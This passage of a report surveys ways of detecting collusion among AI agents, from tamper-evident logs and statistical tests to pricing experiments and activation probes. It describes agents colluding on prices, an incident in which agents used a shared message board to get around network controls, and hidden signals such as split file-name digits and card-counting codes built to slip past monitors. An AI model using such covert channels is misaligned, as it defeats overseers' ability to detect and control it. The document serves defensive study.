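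The contents create most of the privacy risk. Transcripts contain customers' details, and a central log combines information that the organisation deliberately kept in separate departments. The Australian study suggests letting agents work with placeholders while separate software fills in the real names and numbers, which would also leave fewer personal details in the logs. This does little for free text, though, which investigators need when looking for hidden messages. Restricting who may open the contents and recording each time somebody does is a reasonable compromise, but it slows down urgent investigations.

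The record is also of little use if agents can edit it. On 26 June OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package server, and an administrator can usually change a server's own logs. The standard defence is to send every entry immediately to a separate store that accepts additions but no changes, and to give no agent the key to it. The store can also link its entries in a hash chain. If *r_i* is the entry at position *i* and *H* is the function that computes fingerprints, then

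$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

so each fingerprint depends on every entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes all the later fingerprints, and an auditor who kept last week's copy will notice. But the chain cannot restore a lost entry or detect one that was false from the start. There is a cost in speed as well. If agents must wait until the store confirms each entry, all their work slows down, and if they don't wait, an intruder has a few seconds in which to suppress entries. Agents should not be able to read the store either, or they will have another message board.

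An organisation can test its records by trying to use them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs to reconstruct, then measuring how accurate they are, how long they take and which handovers they miss. It would also help to have one test agent leave a harmless note for another to open. If the second agent opens it and no arrow appears in the graph, the organisation has found a gap in its records.

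### When other organisations' agents take part

Now suppose the insurer's payment agent, C, belongs to an outside contractor. The insurer has the record of B writing batch.txt and the contractor has the record of C reading it, so neither can draw the arrow from B to C alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a broken attribution chain. To repair it, the participants need identities that all of them can check and a shared log that none can alter unnoticed. Each participant also signs its own agents' records with a secret key, so the others can check who signed a record but cannot forge one.

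A signature makes it hard for the signer to disown a record later, but it does not prove that the recorded action happened, as the study acknowledges. It also does not reveal an omitted entry, although the other side's record of the same exchange might.

The insurer and the contractor could avoid showing each other everything by comparing hashes and times, and asking for contents only where the hashes match. That protects confidential material but misses any message that an agent rewords before passing it on. They also have to agree on what their entries mean. In one of the study's examples, an order for coffee gives the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. If two organisations combined logs with dates like these, they could put events in the wrong order, even if neither had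 falsified its entries.

A bigger difficulty is that some organisations will not want to share their logs. When sellers' agents collude on prices, the sellers usually gain and their customers pay more, so no seller has much reason to volunteer its logs. The study therefore proposes that the participants' agreement should require them to share monitoring data, and that the operator of the shared marketplace should look for patterns across all the agents. This arrangement is sound where the marketplace has an operator that can exclude participants.

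On the open internet there is no such operator. An organisation can end up there without meaning to, because a customer may send an agent to use a service built for humans. Several partial identity schemes are available. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself to the websites it visits. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, both existing standards, let an agent present claims about itself that others can check. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. That is useful for payments, but it does not show an investigator which run of the agent made the purchase or what the agent had read beforehand.

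*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Secure websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates automatically and for free. Without an equivalent for agents, one that misbehaves can return under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation whose agents work in such places can realistically aim to keep a complete record of its own side of each interaction and mark every outside agent as unverified.

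### Isolation still leaves shared services

All this recording is expensive, so a manager might reasonably ask why the agents need to share a folder at all. If agents share nothing, they have nowhere to leave a message. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to concentrate on limiting what agents can do, through permissions, approvals and closed environments, instead of trying to perfect how they reason. Isolation also reduces the number of pairs of agents that could interact. Dividing 1,200 agents into 60 groups of 20, each with its own copy of every service, cuts the number of possible pairs from 719,400 to 11,400.

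OpenAI intended its agents to stay separate from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, but it still gave them a common package server. Most useful agents need a similar shared system, such as a code repository, a calendar or a payment system, and agents that can reach the web may find outside channels, such as somebody else's wiki. Isolation also doesn't prevent tacit coordination, which needs no channel. Reid and colleagues treat limits on agents' actions as a complement to monitoring, because designers find it harder to foresee every harmful action as agents gain autonomy.

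The records are much easier to interpret when agents are supposed to be isolated. The graph should then have no arrows, so the first one is reason enough to look. When agents are supposed to work together, an investigator has to separate suspicious arrows from ordinary ones. If the agents on OpenAI's server had used separate credentials, the first arrows would have appeared around 13 May, when other agents began to find the notes, about two weeks before staff noticed the board.

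## Tests on what agents say and do

An arrow in the graph shows that one agent could have learned something from another. To find out whether the two coordinated, an investigator can read what they wrote or compare what they did with what unconnected agents would have done.

### Models that read transcripts

The most common tool is a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Someone describes the conduct to look for, the model scores each transcript against that description, and a person checks any transcript that scores above a threshold. The model doesn't need to be trained on past cases of collusion, which hardly any organisation has.

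OpenAI's monitors check agents' reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of misalignment such as deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and getting around safeguards. OpenAI does not list messages between agents as a sign, but the monitors should catch an agent that used a message board to defeat network controls, since that counts as getting around safeguards. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had mostly used such monitors on its internal coding agents and not on the research runs where the message boards appeared.

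The chain of thought makes this work much easier. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that models trying to deceive automated graders were highly explicit about it in their reasoning. It also found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. Outputs alone can be much harder to interpret. In a made-up but typical example from OpenAI, an agent puts an answer to one test question, and a request for the answer to another, inside a web address. In a log of tool calls, this looks like a page request.

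OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may well be true, but the company made the assessment itself, after the event, and gives neither test data nor a false-positive rate. It also says that hindsight helped its retrospective reviews find more of this kind of behaviour, and hindsight probably helped the monitor too. A fairer test would be to run the monitor on an incident its designers had not studied and also count how many innocent runs it flagged. OpenAI has since reported that the reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor, so even if the claim is accurate for the models of July, it may not hold for their successors.

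A monitor that reads one agent at a time can also miss a joint plan, however capable it is. Suppose two agents want to tell a third whether to approve a contract. The first picks 0 or 1 at random and puts the digit at the end of a file name. The second ends its own file name with the same digit for "approve" or the other digit for "reject". Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, so nobody could recover the message from either agent's output alone. The third agent recovers it by comparing the two file names. Unless the agents' reasoning reveals the scheme, a monitor needs to see both outputs together.

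Organisations can therefore use the interaction graph to decide which transcripts a monitor should read side by side. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing teams of agents for collusion. In one experiment, a monitor read the private messages of two agents instructed to favour each other, and reported any plotting to the whole team. The pair's advantage over the other agents fell from 3.8 points to 0.4. But the monitor had access to the private channel from the start, whereas OpenAI's responders first had to find the channel in their case.

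Monitors also have to distinguish collusion from ordinary teamwork, which people find difficult too. Nakamura and colleagues had three people and a model, GPT-5.4, rate the same 36 transcripts for collusion. On the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the median human score was 0.67. It was about 0.4 on two narrower questions about manipulating other agents, where the people also agreed less with one another. Overall, the model matched the human consensus about as well as an individual person did, though a sample of 36 transcripts could reveal only a large difference.

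### Comparing joint decisions with independent ones

Coordination does not always leave suspicious words behind, but it does affect decisions, and an investigator can count those.

Suppose two agents each review the same 10,000 files, and the company releases a file only if both approve it. Each agent approves 10% of the files. If they decide independently, both should approve about

$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 100$$

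files. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$. The agents have in fact jointly approved 160 files, six standard deviations above the expected number, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the files are routine renewals. Both agents approve 33% of these and 7.44% of the rest, which still comes to 10% overall. Independent agents would then jointly approve about

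$$1{,}000 \times 0.33^2 + 9{,}000 \times 0.0744^2 \approx 109 + 50 = 159$$

files, and the suspicion disappears. The agents agreed so often because renewals are easy to approve.

The investigator still has to check each type of file separately, because a total can hide a discrepancy. If the 160 joint approvals were 60 renewals and 100 other files, the total would look normal, even though the agents had jointly approved twice as many of the other files as expected.

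Conditional mutual information does this check in a single number. For two agents' decisions *X* and *Y*, and a circumstance *Z* such as the type of file, it is

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{z}p(z)\sum_{x,y}p(x,y\mid z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

The fraction compares how often a pair of decisions occurs with how often it would occur if the agents decided independently in those circumstances. The result measures, in bits, how much one agent's decision reveals about the other's once the investigator knows *Z*. It is zero when the decisions are independent within every type of file, and positive otherwise.

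Ignoring file type, the two reviewers' decisions share about 0.0028 bits of information per file. Over 10,000 files, even this small amount is very strong evidence of a link. If the joint approvals split into 109 renewals and 51 other files, the shared information is almost zero once file type is taken into account.

The choice of *Z* largely determines the result. *Z* should include what the agents were given, such as the file and their instructions, but not anything they could have used as a signal. If the first agent secretly marks files for approval by labelling them "urgent", an investigator who adjusts for the label will find that the agents act independently among urgent files and among the rest, and will miss the coordination.

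Adjusting for too many circumstances is also a problem, because estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high, and the error grows with the number of groups. If the investigator split the 10,000 files into 50 types, chance alone would add roughly 0.0036 bits, which is more than the original signal.

A shuffle test largely avoids this problem. The investigator randomly reassigns the second agent's decisions among files of the same type, counts the joint approvals, and repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle keeps both agents' approval rates but breaks any link between their decisions on particular files. If almost no shuffle produces as many as 160 joint approvals, something connects the two agents.

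That something could still be their shared training, because shuffling removes ordinary similarity between the agents as well as any coordination. A better baseline is to restart both agents on the same files in separate environments, with no shared storage and no mention of a second reviewer. If the isolated copies also both approve 160 files, agents can reach that overlap without coordinating. This test means repeating the work, so it makes sense only for pairs that already look suspicious. There may be many such pairs, since testing every pair among 1,200 agents at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 36,000 pairs that aren't coordinating.

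### What economists look for in bids

Economists had to solve a similar problem with companies that bid for contracts. In a bidding cartel, the members decide who will win, and the others deliberately bid too high. Bids that rise and fall together are weak evidence of a cartel, because fuel prices affect every bidder.

In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye (2003) first estimated how each firm's bid depended on observable cost factors, such as its distance from the job and how busy it was. They then tested two properties that competitive bids should have. The first is conditional independence, which means that after accounting for these factors, the unexplained part of one firm's bid should be unrelated to the unexplained part of another's. The second is exchangeability, which means that bids should depend only on the firms' circumstances, not their names.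 If two competing firms swapped locations and workloads, their bids should swap too. A cartel member may break this rule by responding differently to a partner's low costs than to a non-member's.

The delivery company with four depots could apply both tests to its agents' bids for loading slots if the bids varied more than they do now. It would have better data than most economists have, because it knows every depot's workload and every agent's instructions. Conditional independence would be a weak test for copies of one model, because they may all misjudge a busy morning in the same way. Exchangeability is more useful, because shared training would not explain why a copy yields to one particular depot and competes with the other two.

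Both tests can miss a clever cartel. If every member worked out its competitive bid and added 10%, the unexplained parts of the bids would stay unrelated and nobody would receive special treatment. The tests can also produce a false alarm if the investigator leaves out an important cost, as in the file example before it accounted for renewals. Competition authorities use screens like these to decide where to look, and organisations should do the same.

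### What the pricing experiments found

In the laboratory, researchers can calculate the competitive price exactly and check whether agents charge more. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) did this with two programs that sold competing products and could not communicate. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish each other for undercutting, and then to return to the high price.

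Critics think such results may be less like collusion than they look. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that several later studies showed prices can also stay high because the programs have not tried enough alternatives. A program that never properly explored low prices cannot learn that undercutting would be profitable.

Language models need no such training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language models in the same kind of market and instructed them to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention retaliation or price wars, or that the rival was also a machine. The agents still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report the same result for the newer GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

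Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices and profits were lower, though still above the competitive level. A company could therefore encourage this behaviour with an instruction that looks harmless, so an investigator should check the prompts before searching for a secret channel.

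Lee extended the experiment to markets with four sellers and to mixtures of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The models were the cheapest each company offered, with reasoning set to the minimum, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. Each of 11 mixtures played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee used the collusion index from Calvano and colleagues:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

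Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^{N}$ the profit under competition and $\pi^{M}$ the profit if all the firms acted as one monopolist. The index is 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In Lee's market, each firm earns 0.08 under competition and 0.20 under monopoly. If three firms hold the monopoly price, the fourth can earn 0.34 that round by undercutting them, so each firm gives up an easy gain by keeping its price high.

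Markets with four Claude sellers reached 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers earned no more than they would have under competition, but their prices had drifted above the monopoly level and driven customers away. An investigator needs to check both profits and prices, because the GPT sellers would have looked competitive on profits alone and like the worst cartel on prices alone.

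The agent that profits most is not necessarily the one that raised the price. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price but earned the least of the three models that sustained high profits, because the other two charged slightly less and took its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, so an investigator who started with the most profitable agent would start with one that followed Gemini's high price.

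A company that wants to break up a cartel should not rely on mixing models. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The only one that was significantly less collusive had one seller from each company. By Lee's account, *Institutional AI* also found roughly as much collusion in mixed pairs as in matched ones. In the same study, forbidding collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but enforcing a rule from outside did.

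Coordination can also have signs other than high prices. *Institutional AI* built on an earlier experiment in which two agents sold two products and divided the market without communicating. Each gave up the product that the other could make more cheaply. Looking for matching behaviour would not detect this, because the agents did the opposite of each other.

Field data suggest that the laboratory results may also hold in real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which looked at areas with only two competing stations. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This is consistent with collusion between the programs, though the study concerns ordinary pricing software, not language models.

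### Agents that plot but do not follow through

A company normally wants its own agents to cooperate, so it needs a way to measure whether a few are working against the rest. Nakamura and colleagues gave teams of agents a shared task with a known score. In one version, the agents divide up software tickets that differ in priority and required skills. In another, they schedule patients and move supplies between hospitals.

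Because the score is known, the researchers can calculate regret, the amount by which a result falls short of a better one. For the whole team it is

$$R = F(x^{*})-F(x)$$

where *F* is the team's score, *x* the choices the agents made and *x\** the best available choices, or those the same agents make under normal conditions. Each agent also has a regret of its own:

$$\delta_i=\max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x)$$

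An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected colluders. Suppose the suspected colluders, A and B, could each have earned 1 point more, while C could have earned 4 more and D 2 more. The average regret is 1 for A and B and 3 for C and D, so A and B have a coalition advantage of 2.

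In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without asking them to collude. They tested 19 models from ten starting positions each, with and without the channel. Coalition advantage was higher with the channel in 11 of the 19 models, which they present in their main results as action-based collusion. But if the channel made no difference, about half the models would score higher by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. In their own significance test, the average gain of 0.31 points was also consistent with no effect (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19).

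The private channel did change what the agents wrote. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rose by 0.51 with the channel, a clearly significant increase. It isn't clear that this was collusion, though. In the example that Nakamura and colleagues print, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which most managers would welcome. In a follow-up with 50 starting positions, GPT-4.1 mini did gain a significant advantage in its actions, but the researchers chose that model because it had already scored high.

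The results were much clearer when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. Fifteen of the 19 models showed a higher coalition advantage, and 15 had a judge score at least one point higher. Even so, some agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose actions that did not serve the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Colluding agents running on Kimi K2 did not gain significantly even when they could choose their tickets first, and they did not take better tickets that were available.

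A monitor that reads messages will flag some plans that fail. Organisations should take those plans seriously, because a more capable model might carry them out. A test based only on actions will miss failed attempts, which are probably the least damaging warnings an organisation will get.

In the hospital experiments, the most damaging pairs included the agent that controlled supplies. When such a pair quietly favoured itself, it did well and the hospitals' overall regret stayed at its normal level, so a manager who looked only at overall performance would have seen nothing wrong. The coalition advantage can reveal this, but it compares the suspects with everyone else, so the investigator must already know whom to suspect. With 1,200 agents, the investigator would have to use the interaction graph to find suspects. Most real tasks also lack an exact score for every possible choice.

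### Whether a group acts as more than its members

Some patterns show up only when three or more agents are examined together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for such patterns in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

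If every agent reacts to "too high" in the same way, the total jumps from one side of the target to the other, so the agents do better if some adjust more than others. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In one, agents received only the basic instructions. In another, they also received a personality, and in the third, they received both a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

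One of Riedl's tests looks for synergy, information that exists only in a combination, like the message in the two file names. For each pair of agents, it measures how much their current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. Another compares the group with the sum of its members:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

*V* is the group's error in a round, and *X_k* is agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. The score is positive when the group's current error predicts its next one better than all the individual predictions added together. It is the wrong test for agents that all do the same thing, because the sum then counts the same information many times and can push the score below zero. The test would therefore not flag the four depots.

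Riedl shuffled the data to get a baseline. Swapping guesses between agents within a round disrupts any stable roles, and shuffling blocks of time disrupts the agents' adjustment to one another. Riedl also used a stricter baseline of simple simulated agents that respond to the feedback but ignore one another.

The results depended heavily on the test. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy between pairs, but only about 3.5% were significant on the group test. A 5% threshold should flag about 5% of groups by chance, so the group test can't identify a particular group, although the combined evidence from all 600 groups was very strong. The instruction to think about others produced the fewest groups with significant synergy, 18%. But in one check against the stricter baseline, only the groups with that instruction passed, so an investigator who used a single test could have judged them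 either the least or the most likely to show synergy.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a 2026 paper, uses Riedl's work as an example of how to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. This approach is reasonable for research, but a company usually has one group to investigate and cannot run it 200 times. The models are also old now, and the game is unusually simple. For now, these tests are better for comparing ways of setting up agents than for deciding whether a particular group has coordinated.

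The game does show that a group can become coordinated without any communication channel, because all its members respond to the same feedback. A company that sends every agent the same daily performance figure creates similar conditions.

### What the tests need, and what they cannot establish

| Test | What the organisation needs | How innocent agents can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads transcripts | Full transcripts, preferably with reasoning, and a graph to show which belong together | They divide up work in private |
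| Joint decisions | Many comparable decisions and the circumstances of each | They share training, or react to something nobody recorded |
| Bids | Repeated bids and every bidder's costs | The investigator leaves out a cost |
| Prices and profits | Enough knowledge of demand and costs to calculate the competitive price | They have not tried lower prices |
| Coalition advantage | A score for the shared task and a list of suspects | Other agents make poor choices |
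| Group prediction | Many rounds, preferably from many groups | They all respond to the same feedback |

Even a correct alarm from a statistical test shows only that the agents' behaviour is linked in a way the baseline does not explain. To find the cause, an investigator can rerun the agents with one thing changed. If the two reviewers' joint approvals fall to the expected level when a shared file is removed, the file was responsible. In a similar test, Fish and colleagues paused a pricing session, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. Prices rose substantially, so the concern about price wars was helping to keep them high.

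This still does not show that an agent meant to break a rule. A reviewing agent that found a note reading "approve all renewals" in a shared folder might have taken it for company policy. Its chain of thought may show whether it did, but a model's stated reasons do not always match how it reached its decision. For this reason, Lee declines to treat the agents' written plans as evidence of why they acted. An organisation can close the folder without knowing what the agents intended, but it should be careful about calling them deceptive. An agent that misunderstood the rules needs clearer instructions, while one that understood them and hid what it was doing should probably not be running.

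## Tests on the models' internal states

An agent can leave a scheme out of its messages and sometimes out of its written reasoning. The model still has to compute what to write, so an organisation with access to the model's internals can record those computations and test them for signs of collusion.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers and computes 5,120 activations per token in each. A single activation is rarely informative, but researchers can use patterns across thousands of them to detect, for example, that a model is lying.

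A probe is a small classifier that learns such a pattern from examples. To build one for collusion, researchers record activations from agents they know to be colluding and from agents they know to be honest, then fit a formula that separates the two. The usual formula is a weighted sum. If *z_j* is agent *j*'s list of activations, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent's suspicion score is

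$$s_j = z_j\cdot d = \sum_m z_{jm}\,d_m$$

where *d* holds the learned weights. With only two activations and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations 2 and 1 would score 2.0, and an agent with activations 1 and −1 would score −0.2.

Probes had already done well at detecting deception by single agents when Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) applied them to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They call the whole procedure, from activations to verdict, HELIOS.

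### From one score per agent to one verdict

A probe gives an investigator one score for each agent, but the question is whether the group colluded. A standard way to answer it is the generalised likelihood-ratio test, which compares two explanations of the scores. If nobody colludes, all the scores vary around the same average, *μ*, with standard deviation *σ*. If some group *G* colludes, its members' scores are higher by an amount *δ*. The investigator knows neither *G* nor *δ*, so the test tries every possibility and keeps the one that fits best:

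$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{\max_{G,\delta}\;p(s\mid G\text{ colludes},\,\delta)}{p(s\mid\text{nobody colludes})}$$

The test raises an alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold. A Λ of 20 means that the scores are 20 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis of collusion as they are if the agents did not collude. This does not mean that the odds of collusion are 20 to 1, because the test fits the collusion hypothesis to those same scores and because collusion may be rare.

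The test takes different forms depending on how collusion affects the scores. If it raises only one member's score, the formula reduces to

$$\log\Lambda=\frac{(s_{\max}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

whenever the highest score is above average, so nothing matters except the most suspicious agent. If it raises the scores of *k* agents out of *n* by the same amount, the result is

$$\log\Lambda=\frac{k(n-k)}{2n\sigma^2}\,D^2$$

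where *D* is the average of the *k* highest scores minus the average of the rest. Rose and colleagues derive both and name them Peak Suspicion and Deception Split. "Highest-score test" and "gap test" are easier to remember.

Suppose honest agents' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an investigator suspects that two agents out of five are colluding. With a threshold of 2.3, either test would wrongly flag about 5% of innocent groups. Here are invented scores for two groups:

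| Group | Scores | Highest score | Gap between top two and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1, 2.0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 | 2.1, no alarm | 2.55, alarm |
| Second | 2.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.6, alarm | 1.38, no alarm |

In the first group, no agent is extreme, but two stand well apart from the other three. In the second, one agent is extreme and has no obvious partner. It might be colluding with an agent whose activations barely changed, or be an honest agent with a strange task.

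An investigator who doesn't know how many agents are colluding can try every *k* from 2 upwards and keep the one with the largest value of *k*(*n* − *k*)*D*². For the first group this gives about 39 for two colluders, 19 for three and 8 for four, so the investigator would choose two. But five agents can form 26 different groups of two or more, and each group tested is another opportunity for a chance match, so the investigator has to raise the threshold. The gap test also fails if all five agents collude, because there are no honest agents to compare them with.

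### Why no test is best

If an investigator knew exactly which agents might be colluding and how much collusion would raise their scores, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the test that catches the most cases at a given false-positive rate. But the investigator doesn't know this, and the best test for two agents with very high scores differs from the best test for four agents with slightly raised ones.

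Rose and colleagues show that the same problem arises over time. Suppose an investigator has 100 scores for one agent. If the agent colluded once and scored 5 that time, its average rises by only 0.05, which is half a standard error and too small to notice. Its highest score would reveal the collusion, because the highest of 100 scores from an innocent agent is usually around 2.5. If the agent colluded constantly and each score rose by 0.3, the average rises by three standard errors, but the highest score looks ordinary.

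Organisations could run several tests at once and investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm, as an earlier version of the study recommended. They would then have to make each test stricter, because five tests that each flag 1% of innocent groups could together flag up to 5%.

HELIOS also includes a method for accumulating evidence of collusion in a running score, which starts at 1. After each interaction, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor that averages no more than 1 if the agents are innocent and should be larger if they are colluding. The chance that an innocent group's score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method at scale, but it suits organisations whose agents interact every day.

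All these error rates depend on knowing how innocent agents score. The two formulas assume that agents' scores are independent, which Rose and colleagues concede is generally untrue. Copies of one model in one conversation may all score high because the topic is sensitive. An organisation should therefore set its thresholds using groups of its own agents that it has good reason to think innocent, rather than using the formulas.

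### Committees, pipelines and a card game

Rose and colleagues tested the approach on NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for groups of four agents. In each colluding run, two agents received secret instructions and a private channel for planning. In the control runs, all four were honest.

The researchers trained the probe on 50 scenarios in which a committee chooses between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. The hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and the colluders have to argue for that patient without mentioning the donor. The researchers then applied the probe, without retraining it, to six other kinds of collusion. In one, an agent writes code with a hidden flaw and its partner writes tests that avoid the flaw. The other five involve stock recommendations, code reviews, biased research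 reports, slanted news and a contaminated knowledge base.

The hardest task for a human reader is a blackjack game. One colluder counts cards and tells its partner through small talk whether the odds are good. Each pair invents its own code. In one pair's code, a complaint about the weather meant "sit out the next hand" and an enthusiastic remark about the table's luck meant "bet 150 dollars".

The study reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random real case a higher score than a random innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.0. Besides the highest-score and gap tests, the researchers tried one that combines several features of the scores, such as their spread, and another that feeds all four agents' activations to a single classifier. A fifth test measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using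 the probe.

| Model | Other kinds of collusion: best method | Average of five methods | Card game: best method | Average of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The columns for the best method overstate how well an organisation could expect to do, because the researchers identified that method after seeing the results, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. On GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, measuring similarity scored 0.99 in the card game but the gap test scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. That model's results also omit three of the six other kinds of collusion, because it refused to collude or its attempts failed the researchers' checks.

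A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a busy organisation needs. On Llama, with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of innocent runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusion outside the card game. Even the 1% is uncertain, because the researchers had only 36 control runs for these tasks. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of 8%.

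In the card game, activations gave much better evidence than the players' conversation. A judge based on Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 colluding runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with no description of the threat, flagged all 40 runs, including the innocent ones. Claude caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs when shown committee examples like those the probe had learned from, and all 20 when shown examples of card counting, with no false alarms in either case. A text monitor can therefore be enough to detect a scheme that the organisation already knows about. The comparison also slightly favours the probes, because Claude had to make a decision about each run, while a perfect AUROC shows only that some threshold would have separated the colluding runs from the innocent ones.

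The probes worked even when the colluders played badly. The partner's bets usually followed the card count, with an average correlation of 0.42. In one game the correlation was −0.88 because the partner bet big at the wrong times, and a test based only on bets would have missed that pair.

The April 2026 version of the study covered only Qwen3-32B and reported lower figures for the other kinds of collusion. Its best method reached 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the same model now. The researchers have since retuned the probe and become stricter about which runs count as collusion, keeping 36 of the 50 committee scenarios instead of 46. Because they made several changes at once, it is unclear which one helped. Not all scores rose. On the task with flawed code and evasive tests, the method that combines several features fell from 0.86 to 0.48. Each kind of task has at most six colluding runs,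 so swings of this size are unsurprising, and one row of these results is too little evidence for choosing a method.

### Colluding, or merely told to collude

A more serious doubt about the near-perfect scores is that a probe could separate the agents by detecting the colluders' private instructions, whether or not the colluders acted on them. Rose and colleagues gave all four agents the same final question, but recorded their activations while each agent's private instructions were still in the text it was processing. In the card game, those instructions told colluders that they were "secretly part of a card counting team".

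The researchers varied the wording and gave some honest agents aggressive personalities, so that forceful language would not mark an agent as a colluder. They also trained a second probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance. That result rules out some faults in the method, but the first probe may still have been detecting the instruction to collude, because no honest agent had one. Its success on new tasks doesn't rule this out, since the colluders' instructions there often mentioned secret coordination too.

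*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a critique of these evaluations, adds a comparison they lacked, with agents that are instructed to collude but refuse. It also gives agents identical prompts and lets each decide whether to join. Every attempt is scored before the vote, including failed ones. Under these conditions, probes could still identify colluding agents from messages they wrote before saying anything suspicious in public. This suggests that probes detect more than the instruction, but a perfect score from a test without such controls is still weak evidence.

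An organisation can find an explicit instruction to collude by reading the agent's prompt. It needs a probe to detect collusion that nobody requested, but the results for probes are much weaker in such cases.

Rose and colleagues tried their Qwen probe on an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents accept or reject each other's work. A software fault cuts the agents' messages short, so neither can check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, the researchers counted at least one agent's behaviour as collusion. The classifier that uses all the activations scored 0.73 and the similarity measure scored 0.64. The other three methods, including the highest-score and gap tests, did no better than chance.

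A flaw in the probe may not fully explain why it didn't react. Claude Sonnet 5 found reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds, and Rose and colleagues accept that some agents may have judged badly rather than colluded. If so, there was no collusion to detect in those cases.

They also simulated part of the Hugging Face incident, using a shared message board on which one agent had asked for help. In 1,152 runs of four agents, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four cases are too few to support any conclusion. The researchers had also applied a probe trained on one model to another with fewer activations by cutting off the surplus. There is no reason to expect the remaining activations to mean the same thing in both models.

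### Larger groups and agents that know about the monitor

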